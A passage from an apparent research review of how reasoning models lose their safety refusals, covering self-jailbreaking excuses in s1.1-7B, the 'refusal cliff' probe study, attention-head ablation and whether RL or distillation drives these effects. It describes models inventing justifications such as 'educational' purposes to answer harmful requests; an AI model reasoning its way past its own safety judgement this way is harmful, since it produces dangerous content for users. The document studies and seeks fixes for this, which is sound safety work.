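Yong and Bach studied one model, s1.1-7B, to find out whether the excuses cause the harmful answers or merely accompany them. They found one direction in its internal activations that corresponds to complying and another that corresponds to judging a request harmful. In 102 cases, they measured the activations along both directions before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence, then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed neither by more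 than 0.2. Pushing the activations back toward "harmful" right after an excuse also made refusals more common.

The excuses only partly explain the harmful answers, though. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance measure was already much higher than in the original instruct model. When Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data, harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, but about 37% of the safe responses still contained an attempted excuse. A model can apparently write the excuse and still refuse if its general readiness to comply is low enough.

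*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. The study cuts a reasoning trace after each sentence and has the model finish the response ten times from each cut, which shows where a refusal becomes likely or unlikely. This part of the study uses only requests where different traces lead to different outcomes, so it can't show how common such requests are.

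### Which of these models had reinforcement learning?

Yong and Bach attribute self-jailbreaking to several kinds of harmless reasoning training, including RL alone. The models they list provide much less evidence for this effect from RL than from SFT.

| Model | Starting point | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 instruct models | SFT |
| Distilled R1 (Qwen 7B and Llama 8B) | Base models | SFT |
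| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4-mini | SFT and RL |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | A distilled R1 model | RL |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL |

Nemotron and UniReason were the only models with RL as their sole listed stage. But Nemotron's developers started from a distilled R1 model, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, and Yong and Bach compared Nemotron with a Qwen instruct model from before the distillation. The measured change therefore includes any effect the distillation had on refusals.

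Huan and colleagues trained UniReason, their GRPO model, from a base model, so it had no trained refusals to lose. The very low baseline rate of harmful answers that Yong and Bach report probably belongs to the finished chat version of Qwen3-14B, since a base model would likely answer more requests harmfully.

The detailed experiments on s1.1-7B cover SFT on 1,000 examples, and none of the nine models shows what happens when an instruct model is trained with RLVR alone. UniReason's traces contain excuses, such as an appeal to "educational" purposes, so a model can write them after training that used no teacher's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that RLVR rewards a model for trying other approaches when it meets an obstacle, and the model comes to treat its own objection to a harmful request as another obstacle. Nobody has tested this directly.

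### A refusal that disappears at the last moment

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations at one token to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimated probability rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

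A small number of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, seem to be part of the cause. Yin and colleagues scored each head by how much it raised or lowered the refusal estimate at the drop. When they switched off the 3% of heads that lowered it most, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which fits Yong and Bach's finding that the reasoning itself partly weakens refusals.

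The probe may detect harmful topics instead of an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from harmless ones. If so, the high score during the reasoning would show only that the model detects the topic. The effect of switching off heads is evidence that the drop is related to refusal, but a probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would be a more convincing test.

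Yin and colleagues list five model families as trained with RLVR, including QwQ, Skywork-OR1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and five models as trained by distillation or by further safety training on distilled models. They found little or no cliff in Qwen3-Thinking or in Phi, whose reasoning version is also on the RLVR list. This suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce a cliff. But these are released models, and their developers may have removed a cliff with additional safety training.

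The closer analysis of the cliff across layers and the repair experiment both used two distilled R1 models, which had SFT but no RL. In the repair experiment, 700 safety examples with large cliffs reduced harmful answers on one test from about 32% to between 3% and 5%. Yin and colleagues did not compare any model before and after RLVR, so whether a cliff appears during RLVR is still unknown.

### What each explanation predicts for a training curve

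The explanations predict different curves for a run that starts from an instruct model and trains only on math. Only the reweighting row follows from a formula, and only if we extend the theorem to prompts outside the training set. The other rows show what we would expect from each proposed mechanism.

| Explanation | Harmful compliance over the run | Other signs at the same checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
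| Reweighting by reward | Flat, however much math accuracy improves | Same result for any model size and algorithm |
| On-policy data | Nearly flat, with slow drift if the model moves far from its start | Much faster change under SFT on a teacher's solutions |
| Self-jailbreaking | Rises as the model's reasoning becomes longer and more exploratory | More excuses in the traces; refusals return when the model answers without reasoning |
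| Refusal cliff | Rises, possibly all at once | Probe score stays high during the reasoning but falls at its end |

Khattar and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests stayed flat over 250 steps. Both the reweighting and on-policy data explanations are consistent with this result, so it can't distinguish between them. A second run on the same problems, using solutions from an earlier version of the model or from another source, would help. If on-policy data protects refusals, compliance should rise faster in that run.

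Self-jailbreaking could appear late in training. R1-Zero began to write "wait" frequently only after step 8,000. If excuses for complying with harmful requests depend on the same habit of reconsidering, a run of a few hundred steps might end before they become common. With a cliff, compliance could rise abruptly even if the internal change is gradual, because the model would switch from refusing to complying only once the score at the end of its reasoning fell low enough.

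The OLMo 3 RL-Zero models that Latif and colleagues tested allow only a rough check of the reweighting explanation, because they had not been trained to refuse. The math model stayed close to the base model, as we would expect from reweighting, but the code model did not.

None of these explanations predicts the late rise in the larger OLMo 3 Think model's refusals, which is the largest change seen so far in any long run. Reweighting could explain it only if refusing earned more reward than complying on some training prompts. That is possible for the general chat prompts but not for the math problems.
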